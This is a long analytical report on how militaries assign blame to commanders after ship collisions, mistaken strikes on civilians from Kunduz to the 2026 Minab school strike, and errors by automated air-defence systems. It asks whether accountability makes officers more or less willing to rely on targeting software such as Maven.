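The claim that captains' careers don't recover after removal is easier to believe, because an officer's later postings are on record even when nobody announced the removal. Junge's *The First Skipper Problem* covers the more than 700 submarine captains of the Second World War. Junge could identify 60 who lost a command, some of them for timidity, and 25 of the 60 later commanded again. Albert Bontier lost command of the submarine Razorback after running it aground in 1944, and had another submarine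 within weeks. A captain today could not expect such a recovery. Even keeping the command may not save a captain's career, and removal counts miss such cases. After a fatal helicopter accident on the destroyer William P. Lawrence, the captain kept the command, but the Navy halted the officer's career once the investigation was over.

### After a collision

A captain cannot use the 1% rate to estimate the chance of being fired after an accident. Suppose that three of 1,500 commanding officers have a serious collision in one year and that their superiors fire all three. Then 0.2% of all commanding officers lose their jobs over a collision, but the rate among those who had one is 100%. Likewise, *b* in the model of the commander's choice is the chance of a sanction once a strike has gone wrong, so no one can derive it from an overall firing rate.

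Two recent collisions suggest that a captain is very likely to be removed after a collision. On 12 February 2025 the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman hit a merchant ship near Port Said, Egypt, without injuring anyone. An admiral removed the carrier's captain eight days later (U.S. Navy, *Commanding Officer of USS Harry S. Truman Relieved*, 2025). The Navy did not release its investigation, which found the collision avoidable, until that December, when it also released one into the cruiser Gettysburg's shootdown of an American jet (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025).

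On 11 February 2026 the destroyer Truxtun collided with a supply ship while resupplying in the Caribbean, and two sailors suffered minor injuries. The Navy relieved Truxtun's captain of command on 22 February, according to its *Navy Relieves USS Truxtun Commanding Officer* (2026). The Navy was still investigating the collision at the time, Navy Times' *Navy fires commanding officer of USS Truxtun following collision with supply ship* (2026) reported.

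The Navy captains in two famous 2017 collisions also lost their commands. Four out of four cases do not prove a rule, since a minor accident that ended nobody's career would attract less attention.

Superiors who spoke to the Naval Inspector General's team in 2010 said that the accident itself had not necessarily led them to remove the officer. They said investigators had later found ignored procedures, or a captain who had long tolerated poor work. The Truman and Truxtun removals came too quickly to fit this account well, though the admirals may have seen early findings. If the superiors are right, an officer whose autonomous weapon hits the wrong target might keep command by showing that the unit followed every procedure, even if the officer cannot explain why the weapon selected that target.

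### The Fitzgerald and the McCain

In June 2017 the destroyer Fitzgerald collided at night with a cargo ship off Japan, and seven sailors drowned in their sleeping quarters. ProPublica used internal documents, court records and interviews to reconstruct what the Navy did next.

Vice Admiral Joseph Aucoin, who commanded the fleet in the region, fired the captain, Bryce Benson, and the second-in-command, Sean Babbitt. Other sailors lost pay or received formal letters. Aucoin decided against courts-martial because he saw serious mistakes but no serious crimes, and because the ship had been short of people and training. Admiral John Richardson, the Navy's top officer, was ready to go ahead without courts-martial, according to an email from his deputy, Admiral Bill Moran. Aucoin held the disciplinary hearings on 18 August.

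Three days later the destroyer John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten more sailors drowned. Richardson fired Aucoin within days, and two of Aucoin's subordinates later lost their posts. The head of the Pacific Fleet announced his retirement after Richardson told him he would not be promoted, and another three-star admiral resigned. The Navy had not dismissed so many senior officers over accidents since the Second World War, and none of these admirals had been aboard either ship.

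Senator John McCain, whose father and grandfather the second ship was named after, demanded a full accounting. Richardson ordered another review of the punishments and assigned it to Admiral Frank Caldwell, the head of the Navy's nuclear programme, who had no known experience of running courts-martial. The first round of punishments did not count as trials, so Caldwell could bring criminal charges over the same facts. In January 2018 he sent five officers and one enlisted sailor to face courts-martial. The charges against the officers included negligent homicide, which carried a sentence of up to three years in prison. The Navy had not charged anyone with that crime after any of its 12 fatal maritime accidents since 1969.

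Three of the accused made deals. The McCain's captain, Alfredo Sanchez, pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, lost $6,000 in pay and received a disciplinary letter. A junior officer who had turned the Fitzgerald into the cargo ship's path also pleaded guilty to dereliction.

The third was Jeffery Butler, a chief petty officer on the McCain, whose case most closely resembles the problem of people using machines they do not understand. Confusion over how the ship's newly installed steering system worked contributed to the collision. Butler admitted that he had failed to train his sailors on the system, on which he had received between 30 and 60 minutes of training himself. He told the court that he should have gone through the manual page by page. His demotion cost him an estimated $200,000 in retirement pay. His ignorance of the system did not excuse him, because learning it had been part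 of his job.

Benson and another Fitzgerald officer, Natalie Combs, chose to fight the charges. In June 2018 Caldwell dropped the homicide charges against them without explanation but kept the dereliction charges. By then Richardson had told reporters that the ships' officers were "at fault" and had told an audience of Navy lawyers that the accidents involved negligence. Under military law a senior commander must not signal the verdict he wants, because the people who run the trial and sit on the jury may depend on him for their careers. In December 2018 the judge ruled that Richardson and Moran had created the appearance of unlawful command influence. A month later he disqualified Caldwell, who had gathered evidence against Benson by asking other sailors questions written by prosecutors. Only Richardson or the Navy secretary was senior enough to appoint a replacement. In April 2019 the Navy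 dropped both cases, and the secretary issued letters of censure instead.

Statements by the senior leaders who most wanted to hold the captain to account helped derail his trial. The statements did not reverse his removal from command, which had required no judge or jury.

Babbitt's career ended too, although he had brought the damaged ship back to port after Benson suffered a brain injury. Aucoin was so impressed that he offered Babbitt a job on his staff in the same conversation in which he fired him. Five months later, Caldwell reprimanded Babbitt for dereliction of duty.

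In *Guest post by Michael Junge, CAPT, USN*, Junge (2018) objects that the Navy judged these officers by results: "Their decisions were not wrong - the outcome was." That objection is fair for some of them, but hard to accept for the officer who steered into the other ship's path.

He also argues that the Navy rarely tries its captains because officers on a military jury are used to making up their own minds, which makes convictions difficult to get. Instead, he says, Navy leaders rely on administrative investigations that they can control. In the interview with Nelson, he accuses some superiors of keeping removed officers formally assigned to sea duty so that those officers could not refuse nonjudicial punishment and demand a trial. One officer from the amphibious ship San Antonio got a trial after a sailor's death, and the jury acquitted him. An admiral then publicly disagreed with the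 verdict.

### If a machine had been steering

Benson was asleep when the ships collided. The officer in charge on the bridge had not called him, though Navy procedure and Benson's own orders required it. In *The Culture of Command*, a paper for the Naval War College, Pyle (2019) asks whether the Navy should have treated Benson differently if he had left an automated system in charge and it had misidentified the cargo ship.

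Pyle, a Navy lawyer, argues that if a captain answers for junior officers, who are unpredictable because they have moods, get distracted and disobey orders, there is no reason to lower the standard for a machine that predictably responds as its programmers intended. But much of the worry about autonomous weapons is that they will be unpredictable. Pyle replies that even a learning system stays within programmed limits, but those limits may still allow it to mistake a minibus for a tank.

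She expects commanders who must answer for machines to limit the machines' autonomy and avoid using them where the outcome is uncertain, roughly as the argument from self-interest implies. But she also thinks the fear of being held accountable could discourage commanders from using more accurate technology, even in self-defence.

Pyle would not, however, hold a commander liable for a mistake that was predictable and fell within the risks society had accepted when it fielded the system. She would also reduce the commander's share of responsibility if a higher authority had ordered the system's use against the commander's advice. Both exceptions seem fair, and they would make delegation safer for a cautious officer, who could point to the approved error rate or to the order.

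Accountability could even lead captains to rely more on machines. In 1987 the crew of the frigate Stark did not use an automated defence system that might have stopped an attack that killed 37 sailors. Pyle suggests that prosecutors could have charged the captain with dereliction for not using it, and that such a case would have encouraged other captains to defer to machines.

### Does the threat of removal make officers cautious?

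In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Milan Vego, a professor at the Naval War College, blames three decades of "zero-defect mentality" for risk aversion, a lack of initiative and distrust of senior leaders. He doubts that Chester Nimitz, who ran a destroyer aground before rising to command the Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, would make captain today.

According to Vego, senior commanders who fear mistakes issue detailed orders and interfere with their subordinates' work. They delegate less to humans, just as step 4 of the argument predicts they will delegate less to machines. But their subordinates also fear mistakes, and respond by waiting for orders. A nervous officer may therefore want to rely on someone else's decision, and an officially approved targeting system could provide one.

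Vego offers little evidence that removals cause any of this. He cites a 2014 survey in which many naval officers reported little desire for higher command, partly because of growing risk aversion. The survey covered officers' opinions of the Navy and their career goals, not their conduct in command. He also calls intolerance of error one of the main reasons for removals over two decades, but his source is a news story about the "Bathsheba syndrome", a name for the ethical lapses of successful leaders. Such lapses, like an affair with a subordinate, are different from the honest mistakes that Vego wants the Navy to forgive.

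Defenders of strict standards reply that crews need protection from bad captains. Vogt quotes an admiral who said that nobody trusts leaders who believe they cannot be held accountable. The Naval Inspector General's 2004 team reported that removals for navigation and seamanship accidents fell from six in 2001–2002 to three in 2003–2004. Those numbers are very small, and the team credited training and closer supervision, not fear. Every captain in the western Pacific in 2017 knew that a collision could end a career, yet 17 sailors still died in collisions. One of the Navy's own reviews blamed the constant assignment of new missions to ships that lacked enough people or training, a problem no captain could have fixed even with a greater fear of removal.

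The debate lacks a causal study of how strict accountability affects commanders' decisions. Researchers would have to compare officers in similar jobs who faced different risks of removal. By the Navy's own figures, the average yearly removal rate over the 12 years to 2010 was 1.42% for the surface fleet and 0.76% for naval aviation. But commanding a destroyer differs from commanding a squadron in so many other ways that researchers could not attribute a difference in caution to those rates.

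The Pentagon has accepted part of the complaint. On 30 September 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told generals and admirals that minor, honest mistakes should no longer follow officers throughout their careers, and he ordered changes to how long adverse information stays in personnel files. He also promised to overhaul the inspector-general system and end frivolous and anonymous complaints.

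A superior can still remove a captain for loss of confidence, as happened to the Truxtun's captain less than five months later. The limits on complaints would mainly help officers accused of bullying. Of the 11 removals over command climate that the Naval Inspector General examined in 2010, ten followed a formal complaint or a criminal investigation. A collision or a bombed building usually comes to light without a complaint, and a strike that kills the wrong people is unlikely to be treated as a minor mistake.

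## Discipline after mistaken strikes on civilians, from Kunduz to Minab

A US Navy captain whose ship hits another ship can expect to lose the command, often within two weeks. Officers involved in a mistaken strike on civilians face much less predictable consequences. The US military disciplined 16 people after its aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, and nobody after a drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. Israel dismissed two officers four days after its drones killed seven aid workers in Gaza in 2024. The deadliest of these strikes hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, and is the only one of the four in which AI software is known to have helped prepare the wider attack. The Pentagon apparently has not yet published its findings on the Minab strike.

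| Strike | What went wrong | Software | Who investigated | Known punishment | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 (42 dead) | A gunship crew mistook the hospital for a building held by the Taliban | A failed data link; a targeting system that was first wrong, then right | US military | 16 people, none of them tried | First suspensions within 8 weeks, final result in 7 months |
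| Kabul car, 2021 (10 dead) | Analysts mistook an aid worker for a bomber | Drone video; no AI reported | US Air Force inspector general | None | Decision in 15 weeks |
| World Central Kitchen convoy, 2024 (7 dead) | A drone team thought gunmen had taken over the convoy | Drone video; no AI reported | Israeli military | 2 dismissed, 3 reprimanded | 4 days |
| Minab school, 2026 (about 156 dead) | The target record still listed the school as part of a naval base | Target databases and the Maven system | A US general from outside the command responsible | Not public | Findings submitted in April 2026 |

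### Three strikes without an AI recommendation

The gunship in Kunduz took off in a hurry, without the usual briefing, and a fault in its data link kept the crew from receiving updates. They were looking for a building that the Taliban had occupied. Because the aircraft had left its usual orbit, the coordinates pointed to an open field, so the crew picked a large building that matched the description they had heard over the radio. It was a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières. When the aircraft returned to its orbit, the targeting system pointed to the correct building, but the crew still relied on the description and fired on the hospital for about half an hour.

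US Central Command, which then oversaw operations in Afghanistan, suspended the people closest to the strike that November. In April 2016 it announced administrative measures against 16 service members, including a general, ranging from reprimands and retraining to removal from command. The investigators had found breaches of the law of war, but the military did not consider them war crimes because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. No one was court-martialed. Less than two years later, the Navy charged officers with negligent homicide over the Fitzgerald and McCain collisions. American military law therefore has charges for unintended deaths, but the military chose not to use them for Kunduz.

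The Kabul strike came three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at the city's airport. Analysts followed the car of Zemari Ahmadi, an employee of an American aid group, for about eight hours and mistook the water containers he was loading for explosives. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Pentagon defended the strike for almost three weeks, until reporters showed who Ahmadi was. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, then found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of the law. He left discipline to the commanders, who recommended none, and in December the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted their advice. Austin's spokesman blamed the deaths on a breakdown in process and ruled out negligence, misconduct and poor leadership.

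Kunduz was also a breakdown in process, so that explanation cannot account for the difference in punishment. The investigators' findings may have mattered more, since they found broken rules in Kunduz and none in Kabul. Naval superiors similarly say they remove captains for ignoring procedures, not for the accident itself. If commanders judge strikes the same way, an officer who follows an approved procedure has little to fear, whether or not the procedure includes a machine.

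The aid workers in Gaza belonged to World Central Kitchen, a charity that had cleared its route with the Israeli military, but the drone team never received that information. According to the Israeli military's own inquiry, an operator mistook a bag for a rifle and the team concluded that Hamas gunmen had taken over the cars. The team hit three vehicles one after another, in breach of procedure. The military dismissed a brigade's chief of staff and its fire-support officer and reprimanded three commanders above them, up to the general in charge of the southern front. Six of the dead were citizens of countries friendly to Israel, and pressure from their governments probably explains some of the speed of the discipline.

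These three cases bear on *b*, the model's chance of a sanction after a wrongful strike, for decisions that humans made themselves. In two of them someone lost a post, but in Gaza the brigade commander was only reprimanded, so the chance that the commander is sanctioned may be lower than the chance that anyone is.

### Twenty seconds per target

Two days after the convoy strike, the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence reportedly used to mark Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. No one has publicly linked Lavender to the strike. Six unnamed intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. After the army checked a sample and found Lavender right about 90% of the time, the officers said, they could adopt its list without examining the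 underlying data. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and described his contribution as a stamp of approval.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If 10% of the names were wrong, the list contained some 3,700 mistakes, and a check that a target is male would catch hardly any of them. (Being on the list did not mean that the army attacked the person, so these are not estimates of deaths.)

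The Israeli military denies this account. It says it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. But officers could barely verify targets despite that rule, and nobody outside the military can check how long they took. The evidence for the twenty seconds is the testimony of a few anonymous people, several of whom appear to have been describing their own actions.

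If the officers are telling the truth, fear of having to explain a mistake did not stop them from giving up most of their control, though they still formally made the decisions. One officer said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine's coldness had made the work easier. His superiors had also approved the method, so an officer who followed it would have had a ready explanation if a name turned out to be wrong.

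### The school that was still a naval base

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school late in the morning on the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran. The staff had just announced that the school was closing because of the war, and many parents were still on their way.

Reports differ on how many people died. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian harm in war, counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. The prosecutor in Minab lowered the official toll from 168 to 156 in April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. American senators cited at least 175 deaths in a July letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). The higher figures probably come from statements Iranian officials made before forensic staff had identified the bodies. Of the 120 pupils in the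 prosecutor's count, 73 were boys, though many reports say the school was for girls.

The building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016. Its watchtowers were gone, and the site had gained public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the military develop targets, still labelled the building a military target when it passed the record to Central Command. Officers there used the outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike.

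One analyst had noticed the changes in 2019, according to Los Angeles Times reporting described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Others reviewed the building several times without correcting the record. The main database dates from the 1980s, staff still enter much of its data by hand, and its replacement is years late.

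CNN's sources say senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date, and approved strikes anyway, including the one on the school (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

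CNN did not name the commanders or its sources. Cohen's account describes a warning that many records were old, but nothing in it suggests that anyone warned the commanders that this building might be a school. The warning about old records was still a reason to look again. American doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Central Command took that step.

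### What Maven did and did not do

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program where staff can plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days. It can suggest and rank targets, and it uses Anthropic's language model Claude to scan and summarise documents. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons. The Decoder reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

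In March, officials told The New York Times that the error at Minab was unlikely to be the result of new technology and looked like a common human error of wartime. The newspaper compared it to the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which also resulted from old data. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, heard much the same from former officers and people familiar with the campaign. The Minab base would have been a deliberate target that analysts had listed long before the war and that military lawyers could examine. Human reviewers would have looked at it again a day or two before the strike. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since an internet search could have turned up the school.

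By September the account had changed, and investigators listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) retells that investigation with open hostility to the administration, and its headline overstates the blame placed on AI. According to Erfan's own summary, some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, and it did not. That is a criticism of the people who relied on Maven at least as much as of Maven.

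The March and September accounts can be reconciled. The database had listed the school as a naval base years earlier, so Maven did not introduce that error, but staff may have checked the target less carefully because they thought the software was doing it for them. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. If Maven had no such function in February, staff were relying on it for a check it did not perform.

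Time pressure made that more likely. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, though many teams worked in parallel and much of the target list was drawn up before the war. Central Command's unit for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site.

Whether a human or a machine made the final decision mattered little at Minab, because an officer who refused to use Maven and relied on the target database would also have found the site listed as a naval base. Retaining control protects civilians only if the person in control can independently find out what the building is.

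### From April to the midterms and after

The military knew almost at once that it had probably hit the school. Analysts finished the first two stages of the standard damage assessment within a week, and their findings pointed to an American strike. Reuters (2026) reported on 5 March that military investigators thought US forces were likely responsible. President Trump blamed Iran two days later. On 10 March a White House spokesperson said the Pentagon would release a full report, according to a timeline from Amnesty International USA. The Pentagon assigned the formal investigation to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named.

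That general submitted the findings to Central Command in April. In May its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). By June senators were threatening to withhold three-quarters of the defense secretary's travel budget until he handed over details. Bloomberg Government took the threat as a sign of frustration in both parties. In July more than two dozen senators asked for the complete, unredacted investigation, and the Pentagon replied that the investigation was ongoing.

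CNN's sources suspected a cover-up. The DIA almost always carries out a third, deeper stage of damage assessment after a noteworthy strike, but by early July nobody had asked it to. Central Command had also restricted access to interviews with people involved in the strike to a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have learned from them. A US official gave CNN a more innocent explanation, saying that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the system. Both explanations could be partly true. A mistake that began with a fence a decade ago takes time to trace, but that doesn't justify keeping its lessons from pilots and planners during a war.

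In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime, and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said the mission's report was not credible. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff to hold back the Pentagon's own report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's account and adds that the Pentagon's report had been nearly finished for months.

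The elections have passed, and the report still appears to be unpublished. Meanwhile, Iran said in November that it had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026). *‘They never came home’* (2026) covers the first civil hearing in Tehran, where bereaved families testified. Both articles are from Press TV, which belongs to the Iranian state, an interested party in the case.

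Cohen, Erfan and Crust News do not mention any discipline over the strike. Someone may still have received a reprimand or lost a promotion, since the military seldom publicises either. But nine months is a long time to go without a public decision on an officer's responsibility, given that the Navy took 11 days to remove the captain of the Truxtun.

### Crootof's case against the process

Rebecca Crootof wrote about Minab in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), published in April, before Bloomberg reported that investigators had cited AI. She argues that it matters little whether an AI was involved, because the Pentagon's process for choosing targets is deeply flawed. She points out that both Afghan strikes happened because people interpreted ambiguous information as confirmation of what they already believed. AI can spread errors like these faster and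 over more targets. Putting a human in the loop will not solve the problem, since people tend to defer to machines and misread their displays.

Crootof thinks the Pentagon already knew how to do better. After the Kabul strike, it adopted a plan for reducing civilian harm and hired about 166 people to carry it out. Researchers who had studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm cases in Afghanistan, and that special operations succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians. She writes that the Pentagon scrapped the policies and eliminated the jobs under Hegseth.

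Bloomberg's later findings mostly support her. "Overreliance on AI" describes a process in which people stopped checking, and a conventional database supplied the error. But her argument may understate how software can change how carefully people work, even when it makes no mistakes. If staff at Central Command did expect Maven to catch stale records, they might have checked more themselves if they had used the same database without Maven, though given the rush, they might have checked just as little.

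Crootof also opposes stretching criminal law to cover such cases, because she thinks nobody should be criminally liable where nobody acted wilfully. She adds that the state isn't responsible either unless there was a wrongful act under international law. She considers both standards appropriate, but together they leave accidents uncovered. Victims aren't entitled to anything, and the institution has little reason to learn. The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed might make Minab a case of recklessness rather than pure accident. Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime depends on the treaty.

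She proposes mechanisms to compensate harmed civilians and formally recognise what happened to them, even where no one committed a crime. She hopes the cost would give institutions a reason to take more care. Such payments are currently discretionary. The United States gave $6,000 for each person killed in Kunduz as condolence, not legal compensation.

Such a scheme would help victims, but it is unclear whether it would change how far a commander trusts a machine, since the government would pay rather than the officer. A defence ministry that had to pay for every mistaken strike might punish officers more often, or it might find that a more accurate machine was cheaper than a careful human. Investigators might also be more candid if compensation did not depend on finding someone guilty.

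### What other commanders could learn from these strikes

An officer could not tell from these four strikes whether a mistaken strike would be punished. Officers are sometimes sanctioned and can lose a command. Sanctions seem to depend on whether investigators find a broken rule and on who is demanding an answer. They are also less certain than sanctions after a ship collision, perhaps because a ship has one captain, while many people work on a target. At Minab, investigators had to examine the work of the DIA, Central Command and the agency that supplies satellite images. Each program added to that chain gives every officer in it something else to blame.

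The reported conduct at Minab is hard to reconcile with the prediction that commanders will insist on decisions they can explain. If CNN's sources are right, senior officers went ahead despite written warnings that would be damaging in any later inquiry. An order for a huge opening assault apparently mattered more to them than possibly having to explain a mistake. Under the model, this looks like a case in which the expected penalty for being slow was high.

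A recent case had also shown what could happen to someone who brought unwelcome facts. The year before, a DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The assessment outraged the White House and Hegseth, according to Cohen, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. Cohen's sources connect the episode to the handling of the inquiry. The episode could also have discouraged people from slowing down the target list, though nobody has reported that it did.

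Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, gives the best reason to think the older norm survives. He told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. If the unpublished report reaches the same conclusion and senior officers lose their posts, later commanders may check more, but they won't necessarily delegate less. Palantir responded to the strike with a new software check, and some targeting experts want automatic comparisons with services like Google Maps. An officer worried about another Minab might welcome both and rely on the machine more than before.

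Four strikes can't establish how common any of this is. They became famous because many people died, or because the victims were foreigners or children, and strikes that attract less attention probably lead to less discipline. The armies differ, much of the evidence is classified or comes from anonymous officials, and only Minab involved a system like Maven. Nobody can therefore use these cases to estimate whether delegating raises or lowers the chance of a sanction, which the model depends on. The cases also leave out the commanders who best fit the argument from self-interest, since any who distrusted a recommendation, worried about their career and held back would have left no strike to investigate.

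## Investigations of automated air-defence errors: who was blamed

Air-defence crews have used partly automated weapons for more than forty years, because an incoming missile can leave them less than a minute to react. They have sometimes shot down the wrong aircraft, and investigators have then had to decide how much to blame the crew and how much to blame the machine. These cases are more direct evidence than the strikes from Kunduz to Minab of whether a machine's involvement protects an officer from blame or attracts it.

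### Elish's moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator takes the blame when a highly automated system fails, despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash so that the people inside do not take the full force. Elish, an anthropologist who had earlier studied the history of lawsuits over aircraft autopilots, develops the idea from two famous accidents.

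In 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The presidential commission on the accident described systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident, and the headlines were about human error.

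Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and one of the junior pilots had pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. French investigators listed the design of the warnings among the causes. American news reports focused on the pilots and mentioned much further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

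Elish traces the pattern partly to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over when something goes wrong. But pilots who mostly watch a computer fly lose practice and attention, so they are badly prepared to take over in an emergency. American rules also make the pilot in command the "final authority" on the operation of the aircraft. If the aircraft crashes after the handover, the autopilot has still met its standard, leaving only the pilot to blame. US naval regulations put captains in much the same position by making their responsibility absolute.

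Elish does not think operators always take the blame. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s when technicians typed certain commands too quickly, while its screen indicated that it had delivered no dose. The lawsuits targeted the manufacturer, and The New York Times wrote of a "computer mistake". She points out that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when others had already established that the manufacturer was at fault. She therefore expects operators to be blamed when an accident is famous at once and they seem to have had a chance to step in, and shootdowns usually meet both conditions.

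A later case went the way she expected. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misclassified her, and the car's own emergency braking was off because Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. (Police said she had been streaming a television show, so she was not blameless.)

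It's easy to find a blamed operator after almost any accident, and Elish chose accidents that illustrate her idea. A fair test needs conditions set in advance. For a shootdown to fit, the crew must have had little real control, the blame must have landed on them, and the technology must have still seemed sound afterwards. Blame that went to the manufacturer or senior commanders would count against the idea, as would evidence that the crew had enough information to avoid the mistake. Elish also writes about public perceptions of fault, not legal liability. The difference matters a great deal for an officer's career, because the navy can promote a captain whom newspapers have blamed.

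### Four mistaken shootdowns

| Aircraft | How the weapon fired | What the crew saw | Time available | Official explanation | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 (290 dead) | The crew launched on the captain's order | A climbing aircraft, which they reported as descending | Under 4 minutes for the captain | Crew misread correct data under stress | One letter of censure, withdrawn |
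| British Tornado, 2003 (2 dead) | The crew acted on the computer's classification | A missile flying at their own radar | About 1 minute | Loose classification rules, generic training, failed identification | None |
| US F/A-18, 2003 (1 dead) | Automatically, once the launchers were ready | A ballistic missile | Almost none after that point | The system mistook the jet for a missile | None |
| US F/A-18, 2024 (none dead) | The crew fired on the captain's decision | An "unknown" contact, which they took for a cruise missile | Not public, but enough, according to investigators | Captain's poor decision, plus faults in equipment and training | Redacted |

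The cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988 when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force shared with civilian traffic. The ship's Aegis system, which links radar, computers and missiles, can engage targets automatically, but that day people decided to fire and launched the missiles.

Most of what the ship's Aegis system recorded was correct. Admiral Fogarty, who led the inquiry, placed the airliner at about 10,000 feet, climbing, and inside its air corridor in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The crew had told the captain, Will Rogers III, that it was descending towards them. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had repeated much of the crew's version in public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran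 Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Crew members also remembered a military transponder code that, according to Snopes, none of the ship's consoles had recorded. The crew sent warnings on distress frequencies, not on the air traffic control frequencies that the airliner's pilots were most likely to answer.

The inquiry largely cleared Aegis. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that navy leaders had feared for weeks that the disaster would discredit the system, but that according to the leaked findings, overwrought sailors were at fault. This closely matches what Elish describes. Blaming the sailors also leaves out part of the system's design. The large screens in front of Rogers didn't show altitude, so sailors had to read it as a number on a small display and work out for themselves whether it was rising or falling. One later explanation is that the computers changed the airliner's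 track number during its approach and reassigned the old number to an American jet that was descending, so Rogers may have received a correct answer about the wrong aircraft. If so, saying that the crew misread the data is accurate in the same limited way as saying that the operators turned off the pumps.

But the blame did almost no damage to anyone's career. Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, who coordinated the ship's anti-aircraft systems, was the only officer censured, for failing to verify the information he passed to the captain. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci decided to withdraw the censure. A year after the shootdown, Rogers took over a group that taught tactics to senior officers. The Los Angeles Times' *Capt. Rogers Begins Job Teaching Tactics* interpreted the posting as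 a sign that the Navy stood by his decision. He later received the Legion of Merit for his time in command, and a press report reprinted in The Lockerbie Case (2015) describes both him and Lustig as decorated.

A navy has less need to blame a captain when it can blame an enemy, as American leaders could. Crowe called it "unconscionable" that Iran had let an airliner fly into a battle, and a White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988) attributed the accident ultimately to the Iran-Iraq War.

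### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Early in the invasion of Iraq, a battery in Kuwait detected an object flying straight at it, which its computer classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew sent an electronic challenge and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The target was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, and both airmen aboard died.

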